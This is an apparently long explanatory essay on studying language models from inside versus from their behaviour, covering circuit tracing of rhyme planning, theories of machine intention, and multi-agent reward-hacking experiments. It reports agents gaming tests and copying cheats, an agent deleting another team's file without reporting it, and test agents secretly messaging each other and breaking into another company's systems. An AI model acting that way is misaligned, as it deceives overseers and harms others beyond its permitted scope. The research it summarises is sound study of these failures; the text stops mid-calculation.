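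A model that writes one token at a time could do this by improvising, with a sensible line about hunger and a search for a rhyme only at the last word. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it, as a person who intended to end on "rabbit" would. The couplet reads the same either way. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation but found evidence of planning.

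### A word chosen in advance

Each layer of a language model contains artificial neurons as well as attention. A single neuron usually has several unrelated functions, so researchers learn little from knowing that it is active. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a *replacement model*, in which a trained substitute approximates the neurons' output using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Anthropic's companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. To find out what a feature responds to, they looked at passages of text that activate it. Some features respond to mentions of Texas, for example, and others make the model more likely to name a capital city.

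The substitute doesn't match the original model exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction that they can't interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Then they draw a graph of how the features affected one another and the output, leaving out minor features. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path went from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

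The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by changing the activity of the same features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

In the couplet, the important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added features for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

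The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. That is far more often than chance, since few lines meant to rhyme with "light" end in "green". The rest of the line often changed to suit the new ending. For example, after "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", adding "rabbit" produced "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit".

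We know less about how often the model plans when nobody interferes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the features may not have captured the plan. Across all their work, they gained satisfying insight with this method into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

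A graph can also predict a model's outputs correctly but misdescribe how the model produces them. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this in a toy model whose mechanism is known. A replacement of the kind Anthropic used can represent a chain of several steps as separate one-step effects. This is a reason to doubt the details of the path from "grab it" to "rabbit". It casts less doubt on the main result, because the researchers changed the original model and the lines it wrote changed as they had predicted.

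Similar experiments have worked on other models. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, altered activations at the end of one line and changed both the rhyme in the next line and the words leading up to it, in models with as few as a billion parameters. Jacopin (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment on two small open models and again found a single place where altering the plan had an effect, but it was the last token of the prompt rather than the line break. Six other methods of examining the activations showed no sign of planning, so a model may have a plan even when one of those methods doesn't detect it.

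### How the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku described its own method wrongly. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. Some of its features produced a rough total, near 92. Others used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced how it calculated 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

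Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its steps also match the steps inside the model. The school method predicts every sum that the model gets right, but its steps are not the ones the model took. The school method and the model's method are different algorithms that can compute the same policy, like the two versions of the lamp-watching device.

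Mistakes can sometimes reveal an algorithm without a look inside. If the correct sum is 95, an answer of 85 could come from forgetting to carry the 1 or from a rough total that is about ten too low. An answer of 105 would be more informative, because it could come from a rough total that is too high but not from forgetting to carry. If a model adds two-digit numbers without mistakes, its answers provide no such clues, and its account of its method can't settle the question, so researchers have to examine its internal computation.

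The model could have given the wrong account of its arithmetic without lying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process that gave it no access to its own steps. A model's statements about its intentions could be wrong for the same reason.

The researchers learned more about the addition features by looking at other kinds of text. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with those for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Varied situations were useful, but the model didn't have to interact with anyone because the researchers could supply the text.

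### Is a planned word an intention?

Drawing on Michael Bratman's work, the philosopher Iwan Williams assessed states like the "rabbit" features against five marks of intention. He concludes in his abstract (PhilPeople, *Iwan Williams*) that language models have states that resemble intentions in many ways but differ from human intentions in important ones.

He considered two kinds of state. *Output features* directly affect how probable particular words are. *Function vectors* represent a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains "hot, cold; big, small; tall", the task is to give opposites. Researchers find the attention heads that matter most for the task, average each one's output over many prompts, and add the averages together. Friedman and Duede summarise how the two kinds of state did:

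| Mark of intention | What it requires | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to make the world match its content | Plausibly met |
| Distance in time | It can concern an outcome that is some way off | Met for at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | More than one outcome can satisfy it | Met |
| Commitment | It fits with other intentions, is fairly stable and ends deliberation | Doubtful |
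| Planning | It works together with other intentions in larger plans | Partly met |

In one of Anthropic's poems, adding the "rabbit" features produced the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the features seem to stand for something broader than the word "rabbit".

Williams doubts that the model is committed to the rhyme it chooses, because the words it doesn't choose still influence what it writes. A person who has made up their mind is supposed to have stopped weighing the alternatives. In Friedman and Duede's version of the example, a model that has settled on "hat" often writes a line that would also suit "cat".

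Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan well also keep a fallback in mind. We often choose a way of carrying out plan A that makes it easy to switch to plan B, so plan B affects what we do even if we never need it. They use this to argue that examining a state in isolation doesn't tell us which account of the model is right, and they don't insist that this one is.

The reply shows that the model could be committed to one word even if a second word has some influence, but it doesn't show that the model is committed. Suppose a woman buys a train ticket and also checks the bus times. The bus is her fallback because she will take it only if something goes wrong with the train. We don't know whether "habit" was a fallback in this way. The model used "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", but it would also have done so if it had been undecided and "habit" had been a close second.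 A better test would be to strengthen "habit" slightly and leave "rabbit" alone. If the model is committed to "rabbit", this should make little difference.

In the two models Jacopin studied, the choice comes early, particular attention heads carry it through to the output, and no later layer corrects it. This may not be commitment in Bratman's sense, which resists reconsideration but allows it, because the models may be unable to reconsider the choice at all. When Anthropic's researchers forced "green" on a model as the planned word for a couplet whose first line ended in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" and left the couplet unrhymed. A poet who meant to rhyme would probably have noticed the problem and started the line again. The result counts against coherence between the planned word and the aim of rhyming, but it is weak evidence about ordinary poems, where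 no one forces a word on the model.

Other researchers infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour alone. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of intention that can be applied to behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives a simple version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when someone else has already secured that outcome. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is having a heart attack, and it tells him to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice when he says an ambulance is already on its way, it intended to get him to call one.

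This test needs at least two situations but no access to the chatbot's insides. Its weakness is that a chatbot might change its advice just because people in its training text rarely tell someone to call an ambulance that is already coming. An interpretationist may not mind, but a representationalist will want to know whether a state representing the call produced the advice.

### The feather and the electric fish

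Friedman and Duede turn their doubts about particular experiments into what they call the *ecological critique*. They argue that we have to see how an agent behaves in different surroundings to tell an intention from something that merely resembles one, and that current methods for examining a model's internal states don't show us this. Their critique is close to the evidential claim, and they raise the same worry about probes for belief.

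They take their model from neuroscience. In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues criticised their field for concentrating on brain circuits while neglecting the behaviour they produce. In one of their examples, someone who had only an ostrich feather to study would never discover that birds fly, or that feathers are useful for flying. It is better to begin by watching birds, notice that they fly by flapping their wings, and then ask what feathers contribute.

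Their other example concerns weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two fish meet, each changes its field so that they don't jam each other. Researchers mapped this response using signals that covered the whole fish. When they observed the fish hunting, they realised broad signals usually come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

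The fish example applies to language models better than the feather example does, because few people try to understand a model from one isolated part. The researchers had been studying a whole animal with the wrong signals, as someone might study a language model with prompts for which planning is never useful. Lindsey and colleagues found a planned word partly because they chose a task in which planning helps. But the fish example doesn't show that observing behaviour is enough, because the researchers learned which signals to use by watching the fish hunt and still had to look for the filter.

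Friedman and Duede propose to start with behaviour. They treat a language model as a conversational agent whose environment is the conversation, and suggest four ways to vary it. Researchers can retrain the model or rewrite its standing instructions, give it different prompts, change the tools it can use, and change how much of the earlier conversation remains available to it. To investigate whether Claude 3.5 Haiku intends to rhyme, for example, they could:

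- instruct it never to mention animals;
- ask for free verse that begins with the same line;
- give it a rhyming dictionary to search;
- remove the first line from its context before it writes the second.

If the model found another rhyme when "rabbit" was forbidden, used the dictionary when it was stuck, and stopped rhyming when asked for free verse, we would naturally say that it had intended to rhyme. We still couldn't tell from this behavior whether it had chosen the last word in advance.

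They also want tests to be *severe*, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. Producing a rhyme is not a severe test of planning, because a good improviser would often pass. Adding "green" at the line break is a more severe test, because a model that ignored everything there except the rhyming sound would be very unlikely to build a line around that word.

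As an example of their approach, Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. The models then debated the subject, tried to persuade each other or read about it. When the researchers repeated the test, both the models' stated views and their choices had shifted significantly. This is useful to anyone who plans to leave a model running through a long conversation. As Friedman and Duede acknowledge, we can state the result without assuming that the models believe anything.

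That helps if we want to know when to trust a model, but it means they often set aside the question Williams asked. They are also cautious about generalising, and accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another and that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. A person who only watches the model has to worry about that second possibility in every setting.

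### The Chomsky module

Cappelen and Dever go further than Friedman and Duede by arguing that tracing a model's mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding its mental states. As Friedman and Duede describe the argument, we imagine that the brain contains a "Chomsky module", which constrains what the brain does without taking part directly in its neural circuits. Researchers who recorded only neurons firing would never discover the module, yet any explanation of how the brain works would have to include it.

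Anthropic's method has roughly this kind of blind spot. The replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the graph leaves out any step that works by changing those patterns. Lindsey and colleagues found such a step when the model gives the opposite of "small" in several languages. It gets from the idea of an opposite to the idea of "large" partly by redirecting attention, and that step is crucial. They call this a kind of counterexample that exposes a weakness in their approach.

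But researchers can fill such gaps by using other methods to examine the network's internals. Jacopin examined attention directly and identified heads that carry the planned word to the output. Any module that affects what a brain or a network does must do so through some physical or computational route, which someone with suitable tools could in principle find. The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat one method's graph as the whole mechanism, but it doesn't show that studying mechanisms can't reveal an intention.

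### Why the two methods need each other

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour "at best, misleading". Researchers need to observe behaviour to know what needs explaining, such as a model's ability to rhyme. They also use it to choose between possible mechanisms, by looking at unusual cases and at how performance breaks down. When they alter a feature to find out what it does, they usually judge the effect by what the model then writes. In the couplet experiment, for example, the researchers measured the effect of "green" by reading the poems.

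Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Depending on their settings, researchers may find one feature for rabbits or several narrower ones. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand, so the single "rabbit" state in their simplified graph is partly their own choice. Pluralists accept this grouping if it helps to predict and control the model, and think another grouping may suit another purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the network contains one ideal explanation, and that researchers' explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. The experiments don't settle the disagreement, since the "rabbit" features could change the ending whether or not they form a natural unit.

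Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as explaining the model alone, and defend this as a way to discover the causes of its outputs. But they attribute behavior only to the whole system, which includes the software that picks each token. They regard the field's focus on models as a historical accident and think a new field could explain whole systems.

Even with a couplet, the difference between model and system can affect whether there seems to be an intention. Suppose that only two endings are possible, and that the model gives "rabbit" a score of 2 and "habit" a score of 1. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities gives

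P(rabbit) = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 73%.

If a small nudge raises the score of "habit" to 1.5, the probability of "rabbit" falls to about 62%. Software that always picks the most probable word, as Anthropic's did for the original couplet, would still write "rabbit" every time until the score of "habit" passed 2. The system would seem firmly committed to "rabbit" even though every nudge changed the model's probabilities. If the software instead picked words at random according to their probabilities, the same model would end the line with "habit" 27% of the time before the nudge and 38% after it.

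So anyone asking whether there is a commitment has to say whether they mean the model's or the system's. Tracing the model's features can reveal a commitment in the model. To establish one in the system, we also need to know how the software chooses words, which we could learn by reading its code or running it many times.

### Same result, different strategy

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, explain what behavioural tests add to ordinary scores. Suppose two coding agents try to fix a bug, and both produce code that passes every test supplied. One has fixed the underlying fault, while the other has written special exceptions for the cases in the tests. Both get the same score, but only the first repair will work on new cases.

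They define a behavioural test in terms of policies. Write M(π) for the score that policy π achieves and φ(π) for the property we care about, such as the strategy it follows. The score fails to identify the property if two policies, π₁ and π₂, can have

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂).

A behavioural test B analyses what the agents do, and must give different results whenever the property differs. For the coding agents, B might measure how many special cases each adds, or run their repairs on new inputs. For a customer-service agent that gets good ratings, B might vary the complaints, since an agent that offers everyone a full refund will respond to them all in the same way.

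If two agents always add perfectly, no such test could distinguish one that carries the 1 from one that combines a rough total with a last digit, because B depends only on the policy. A graph of their features might distinguish them. Cherep and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. Behavioural tests can identify a pattern, and researchers can then investigate the mechanism that produces it.

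### Buttons that weren't there

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried this on an agent that uses live websites. The agent was built on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, it received a list of the page's available actions and had to choose one. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to type into a search box that was not among its options, although it could have clicked "Shop".

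The invented actions were often sensible. They tended to involve elements with names such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", as if the agent had settled on a strategy before checking whether the page allowed it. The same typing could count as a search or as a mistake depending on the page, which supports the constitutive claim for actions.

Looking inside gave the researchers an early warning. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid action at random, the probe would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. They also found that they could prevent many of these mistakes by shifting the activations along a direction taken from a probe at a slightly later point. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for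 all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to

0.326 × 0.15 + 0.674 × 0.07 ≈ 9.6%.

A purely behavioural test could have measured how often the agent made these mistakes, but it couldn't have detected one before the agent wrote anything. Even so, the researchers couldn't explain how the agent reached its decisions. When they adjusted the components that seemed most involved, the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes. The decision appeared to depend on many parts of the network.

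The agent's own past actions also made it harder to find the cause of an output. Researchers usually do this by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect, such as naming Dallas or Oakland. On a live website, each action changes the next page and adds to the record of what the agent has done, so two runs soon have little in common. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same item, and it could recover its choice from that record even when the researchers corrupted its internal representation of the list. To explain those choices, we have to cite the earlier steps as well as the current page, as the explanatory claim requires.

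Aghzal and colleagues then changed the agent's action list from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list. The probe became much less accurate, and shifting the activations along its direction lost much of its effect. The direction that had seemed to mark the agent's decision to invent an action also depended on how the list was written. The researchers could discover this only by trying the probe in a second situation.

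## Agents that copy cheating: the same model in different company

Aghzal's web agent worked alone, using a web page and a record of its own actions. Many agents now work in teams, where they also read what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how reading this affects *reward hacking*, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

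Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer whenever it received that test's input.

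Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

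### Which comparisons are experimental

The comparison between 94% and 4% isn't randomised, because it sorts agents by what their teammates did. Some problems may lead to more cheating than others. Teams working on those problems would then have more cheats in their records and more new cheats, even if no agent copied another.

Vaid also planted records, which avoids this difficulty. In one experiment, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when the record showed no accepted cheat, 96% when it showed one and 100% when it showed three. For gpt-4.1, an older model, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%. These comparisons are fair even though Vaid doesn't describe assigning agents to the conditions at random. Each condition used fresh copies of the same model, and most experiments ran six copies on each of 14 problems per condition, so the groups couldn't differ beforehand as groups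 of people can.

In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. This comparison again groups agents by what others did, but Vaid did control whether the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in the networks with warnings, compared with 30% in those without. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though their networks also had a planted cheater.

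Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to get fraudulent proofs past the checker. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. Outside the laboratory, what an agent is already doing may also lead it to others that cheat. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents that learned exploits from a message board would probably not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat.

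The experiments with planted records give the best evidence of cause and effect, but they involve the least interaction. An agent could edit its code and run the tests, but it could not change what its teammates had written, so their work was only an input. These experiments show that explaining why an agent cheated requires citing what it read. The networks without warnings give more support to the explanatory claim, that a good explanation must cite the agent's interactions. In those networks, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, as the cheats from one round became examples for the next.

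### Permission or method

If a teammate's cheat is labeled as accepted, the label might lead an agent to treat cheating as allowed, or the code might show the agent how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Only the first explanation has to attribute something like a belief to the agent.

Vaid found evidence for both. Of 68 single agents that had no teammate's code to copy but were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. When agents saw a record of an accepted cheat, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. But 68% is still high, and rejection didn't stop the copying. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

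Vaid also examined the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe trained to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was permitted), agents scored 0.49 when they saw a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when they saw the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label itself acts as permission.

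Warnings worked well unless the cheat in the record was labelled as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the cheat was labelled as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The model's weights stayed the same. After agents had seen an accepted cheat, 70% of them cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation. A single policy can still produce all these results, because it determines what the agent does after each history, including those in which teammates cheated.

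Tests of gpt-5.6-luna on its own would have given little reason to expect a rate of 94% in teams. This fits Friedman and Duede's ecological critique and supports the half of the evidential claim that concerns people who can only watch an agent.

### The same scenarios, different models

The security startup Gray Swan tested different models in the same situations. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did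 not report the deletion.

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios alone can't explain a 62-point gap. Vaid also found large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat.

How often a model copies cheating also depends on the kind of cheat, so we can't rank models once and for all. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models ten pieces of code from an agent whose training had led it to cheat. When that agent's usual cheat was to add a file that changed how test results were reported, Opus 4.7, an earlier Claude model, cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When the usual cheat was to end the test run early, the rate for Opus 4.7 was only 18.6%. Hu and colleagues think the added file spread more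 easily because it looked like ordinary testing code. They also warn that a low rate of copying doesn't necessarily show good values, because the model may be unable to make the cheats work.

### Why neither cause has a fixed share

If both the model and the agents around it affect cheating, we may not be able to say how much each contributes. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why the same question about genes and environment often has no answer. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions to a wall by counting each man's bricks. But if one man makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick won't tell us who contributed more.

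Suppose two models cheat at these rates, which are invented:

| | Honest teammates | Cheating teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 90% |

The rate rises by 80 points when we go from Model A among honest teammates to Model B among cheating ones. Changing only the model or only the teammates leaves the rate unchanged, so whichever we change second adds all 80 points. We can therefore credit the whole rise to either cause by choosing which to change first.

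Statisticians often try to avoid this problem by dividing up the variation across a population. Suppose half the agents use each model, and half of each group have cheating teammates. The overall average is 30%. Model A's agents average 10% and Model B's average 50%, both 20 points away, so the model accounts for a variance of 20² = 400. The same calculation gives 400 for the teammates. The total variance is

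(20² + 20² + 20² + 60²) / 4 = 1,200,

so another 400 is left over, which comes from the particular combination of model and teammates. Each of the three accounts for a third.

Lewontin objected that these shares depend on how common each combination is. If a proportion p of each model's agents have cheating teammates, the model's share in this example is p/(2 − p). The teammates and the combination each account for (1 − p)/(2 − p).

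| Agents with cheating teammates | Model | Teammates | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |

The model's share rises from 5% to 82%, although each model would still behave as it did before in any given company. Removing one source of variation can even increase the total variance. If every agent in the evenly split population used Model B, the variance would rise from 1,200 to 1,600.

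Lewontin allowed an exception for causes whose effects add together. If cheating teammates added 40 points to every model's rate, we could attribute 40 points to them whichever model we used. When effects don't add together, statisticians say the causes interact. Gry Oftedal distinguishes this strict sense from a looser one, in which causes interact whenever both contribute. In the explanatory claim, an interaction is instead an exchange between an agent and its surroundings.

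The effects in Vaid's experiments aren't additive either. When there was no cheat to copy, agents told that code passing the tests would be accepted cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 6% for agents not told this. When the record showed a cheat labelled as accepted, the same information raised the rate only from 81% to 96%. These figures come from two experiments with somewhat different set-ups, and a rate of 81% has little room to rise. Even so, how much this information raises the rate depends on what else the agents saw.

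Lewontin recommended studying the *norm of reaction*, a table of what each genotype produces in each environment. He thought this was impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same human genotype in many environments. Researchers can easily do this with AI models by running copies of the same model in different environments. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, each with three sets of instructions. Instructions not to cheat reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to as little as 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

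Such a table still leaves out the factors behind the effects it records. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. Similarly, Vaid's results show that gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5 respond differently to an accepted cheat, but not which features of their training or weights are responsible. To find out, researchers would have to study how the models were made or how they work inside.

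### Is running an agent the quickest way to predict it?

Peter Park doubts that studying a model's insides will help much with prediction. In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), he borrows the idea of *computational irreducibility* from work on ecosystems. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out is to let every step happen. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without working through everything in between, but ecosystems are often irreducible because they have many parts that affect one another and nobody can list in advance every feature of the surroundings that will matter.

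Park thinks the same is plausibly true of a very capable AI agent in a complex environment. If so, the most efficient way to predict what the agent will do is to run it in that exact environment, and data about its internal workings provide no shortcut. He says the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, failed for this reason.

One reader, Erik, replied that we can't predict the chess program AlphaZero's moves without running it, but we can predict that it will win if we know roughly how it works. Researchers might likewise find a computation inside a model that checks whether the model is still being tested, and learn something important without predicting any particular action. Another reader, Beth, pointed out that we predict people quite well from their goals, habits and knowledge. A third objected that predictability comes in degrees. Chemists'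 simplified models work well in new situations and ecologists' often don't, and it isn't clear whether the study of neural networks will be more like chemistry or ecology.

Park accepts that coarse predictions are possible but expects them to be limited in scope. He and Erik still disagree only about whether researchers can get them from a model's insides quickly enough to be useful. The comparison with the brain only weakly supports Park's pessimism, because networks are far easier to inspect and experiment on. His argument also makes it easy to overlook a drawback of running the agent. As Erik says, testing whether a model would betray its users requires giving it what looks like a real chance to do so. Park proposes building secure facilities for such tests, like the laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

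Vaid's results partly support both sides. Vaid had to run thousands of agents to discover how readily they cheat among other agents. Now that we have the results, we can predict that most gpt-5.6-luna agents will cheat if they see an accepted cheat on a similar problem, without running them again. We can't predict what code they will write, since every agent that cheated in the experiment where Vaid checked this wrote original code. Even the prediction that most will cheat needs care, as the second problem in the networks shows.

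### Weather, molecules and neurons

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott reach a conclusion close to Park's. They class modern AI models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections between them. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain what someone did by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

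They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, while the weights of a large model take up terabytes. If the explanation captured everything the model does, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model.

This is a strong argument against expecting a complete explanation of a model, but a weaker one against explaining one behaviour at a time. "The model chose 'rabbit' at the line break" is a short explanation of one line of verse, and it held up when researchers tested it. Dennett's bets on a noisy pattern also show that a description with exceptions can be worth having. Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that losing a few one-dollar bets is very different from missing the one situation in which an agent does serious harm.

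Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In one 2023 study, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model responsible for a single task, and their account worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave less priority to a leading method for finding features after it did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Still, "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh, given the successful edits to the Othello network and the rhyming couplet.

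Their alternative is to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to change what a model does, which still involves looking inside the model. So even if they are right about complex systems, it follows only that we may need to describe an agent's algorithm at a higher level than individual neurons, not that we should explain the agent by its interactions instead.

### Machine behaviour as a field

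Some researchers prefer to start from the outside, with how AI systems behave. In 2019, Rahwan and colleagues proposed a science of machine behaviour, in which researchers would study these systems empirically, much as they study the behaviour of animals and people. Others have since extended the idea to groups. Tsvetkova and colleagues proposed a sociology of mixed networks of people and machines, and Brinkmann and colleagues have studied how AI systems create and pass on culture.

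Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, organise this work around language-model agents. They sort the influences on an agent into its own traits, the constraints of its environment and the feedback it receives from others. Their examples include agents in a virtual village that organised a Valentine's Day party, and agents that began by competing and gradually learned to cooperate. They recommend observing agents systematically, changing one condition at a time and using theories from the social sciences to interpret the results. Vaid does all three, and takes the hypothesis from research on how people follow a group's example.

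Zhang and colleagues present their approach as a complement to studying models from the inside. They write that "the model is to behavior what the brain is to action", meaning that the model makes behaviour possible but doesn't determine it. This agrees with the product formula, in which a history has a probability only once we specify both the policy and the environment.

They are less convincing when they say that people who study models treat them as fixed functions, while people who study behaviour treat agents as dynamic and dependent on context. Vaid's agents were both, since their weights were fixed and their behaviour changed with what they read. How much it changed depended on the model. An accepted cheat in the record led nearly all gpt-5.6-luna agents to cheat, but no Claude Opus 5.5 agents.

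## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what did the agents want?

Vaid planted most of the cheats that other agents copied, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found one another without anyone planning it. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Journalists explained the break-in by what the agents wanted, and critics soon objected that the agents didn't want anything.

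### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each test, an agent has to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the test environment as isolated from the internet, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect what the models could do. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

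*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

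Many of these agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's authors estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about AI, points out in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore

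(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

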